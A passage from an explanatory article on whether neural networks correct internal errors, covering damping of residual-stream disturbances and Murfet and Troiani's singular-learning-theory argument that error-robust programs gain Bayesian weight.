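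The effect is small. To produce the same response, an equal mixture of two directions must be √2 · 2^(−1/p) times as large as a single direction, which is only 1.05 times at p = 2.3. The result fits error correction that protects features, but a non-linear computation that uses those features for another purpose could also produce it.

Even if the theory is right, it doesn't explain well why a network would damp an overactive component. A cleanup rule could remove every reading below 0.5 and leave larger ones unchanged. It would cancel a stray disturbance of 0.3 (a gain of −1) but wouldn't respond if a feature at strength 1 rose to 2 (a gain of 0). In Gemma 2 9B, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that turning the stream towards a wealth or gender direction changed later activations more than an equal turn towards a random one. The network seems to correct noise and let strong, meaningful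 signals through.

### Programs that survive errors

Murfet's 2024 argument, which prompted the rumour about sublayers, concerns a form of learning in which programs that tolerate errors have an advantage. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) develops the argument for Turing machines, simple abstract computers that follow a written list of instructions. In the paper's setting, the machine has a small probability ε of misreading an instruction each time it reads one.

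A program is robust to s errors if its output stays correct despite any s misreadings of the chosen instructions. For example, a program might do a calculation three times and take the majority answer. If a misreading spoils only one of the three, and the voting step works, the program is robust to one error.

A program without this protection gives a wrong answer with a probability roughly proportional to ε. A program robust to s errors fails only if there are at least s + 1 misreadings, so its failure probability is roughly proportional to ε to the power s + 1. The loss is roughly proportional to the square of the failure probability. Ignoring constant factors, keeping the loss below 10⁻⁸ requires an ε below 0.0001 for an unprotected program, but only below 0.01 for one robust to a single error, a range 100 times as wide.

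Bayesian learning favours the wider range because it spreads probability over all settings that fit the data, including slightly faulty versions of each program. The learning coefficient, λ, measures this advantage, which is larger when λ is lower. For one instruction, robustness to s errors limits λ to at most 1/(2(s + 1)), so the limit falls from 1/2 to 1/4 when s rises from 0 to 1. (Murfet's earlier calculation gave a looser limit of 1/(s + 2).) With n examples, a solution's weight varies roughly as n to the power −λ. If λ equals the limit in both cases, a program robust to one error has about 32 times the weight of one robust to none after a million examples.

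For d possible kinds of error, the limit becomes d/(2(s + 1)). Murfet and Troiani apply this formula to a machine that checks whether a short string contains the letter A. For 24 of the 30 ways to alter the machine's instructions, a single misreading can't change the answer on any of the six strings they test, so the limit for those 24 is 6 instead of 12.

That result assumes the other instructions are free of errors. In a complete program, the correction code could also fail, and adding it could raise λ. Murfet and Troiani state that the restricted limit doesn't establish anything about the full set of possible programs. It is also only an upper limit, so it can't show that a robust program always beats an alternative.

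The argument is even harder to extend to transformers, because a transformer doesn't randomly misread its weights. The closest equivalent to an error is a weight that training has set slightly wrong. Suppose such a weight makes an early component write too much, and later layers remove 90 per cent of the excess. If the loss rises with the square of what remains, the added loss falls to a hundredth of what it would have been, and the range of acceptable values for that weight becomes ten times as wide.

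With partial damping, the loss still grows with the square of the weight's error, so λ doesn't change. Partial damping therefore gives an advantage that stays the same as the amount of data increases. To lower λ, the network would have to cancel the leading part of the error completely, but most of the damping researchers have measured is partial.

Transformers also learn by gradient descent, which may not lead to the same solutions as Bayesian learning. Murfet and Troiani cite earlier work linking a network's sensitivity to errors during a forward pass with how well it performs on new data, but that link doesn't show that training makes the network correct those errors. A direct test would add small random errors to the weights throughout training and check whether the later layers' feedback gains became more negative than in an otherwise identical model trained without them.
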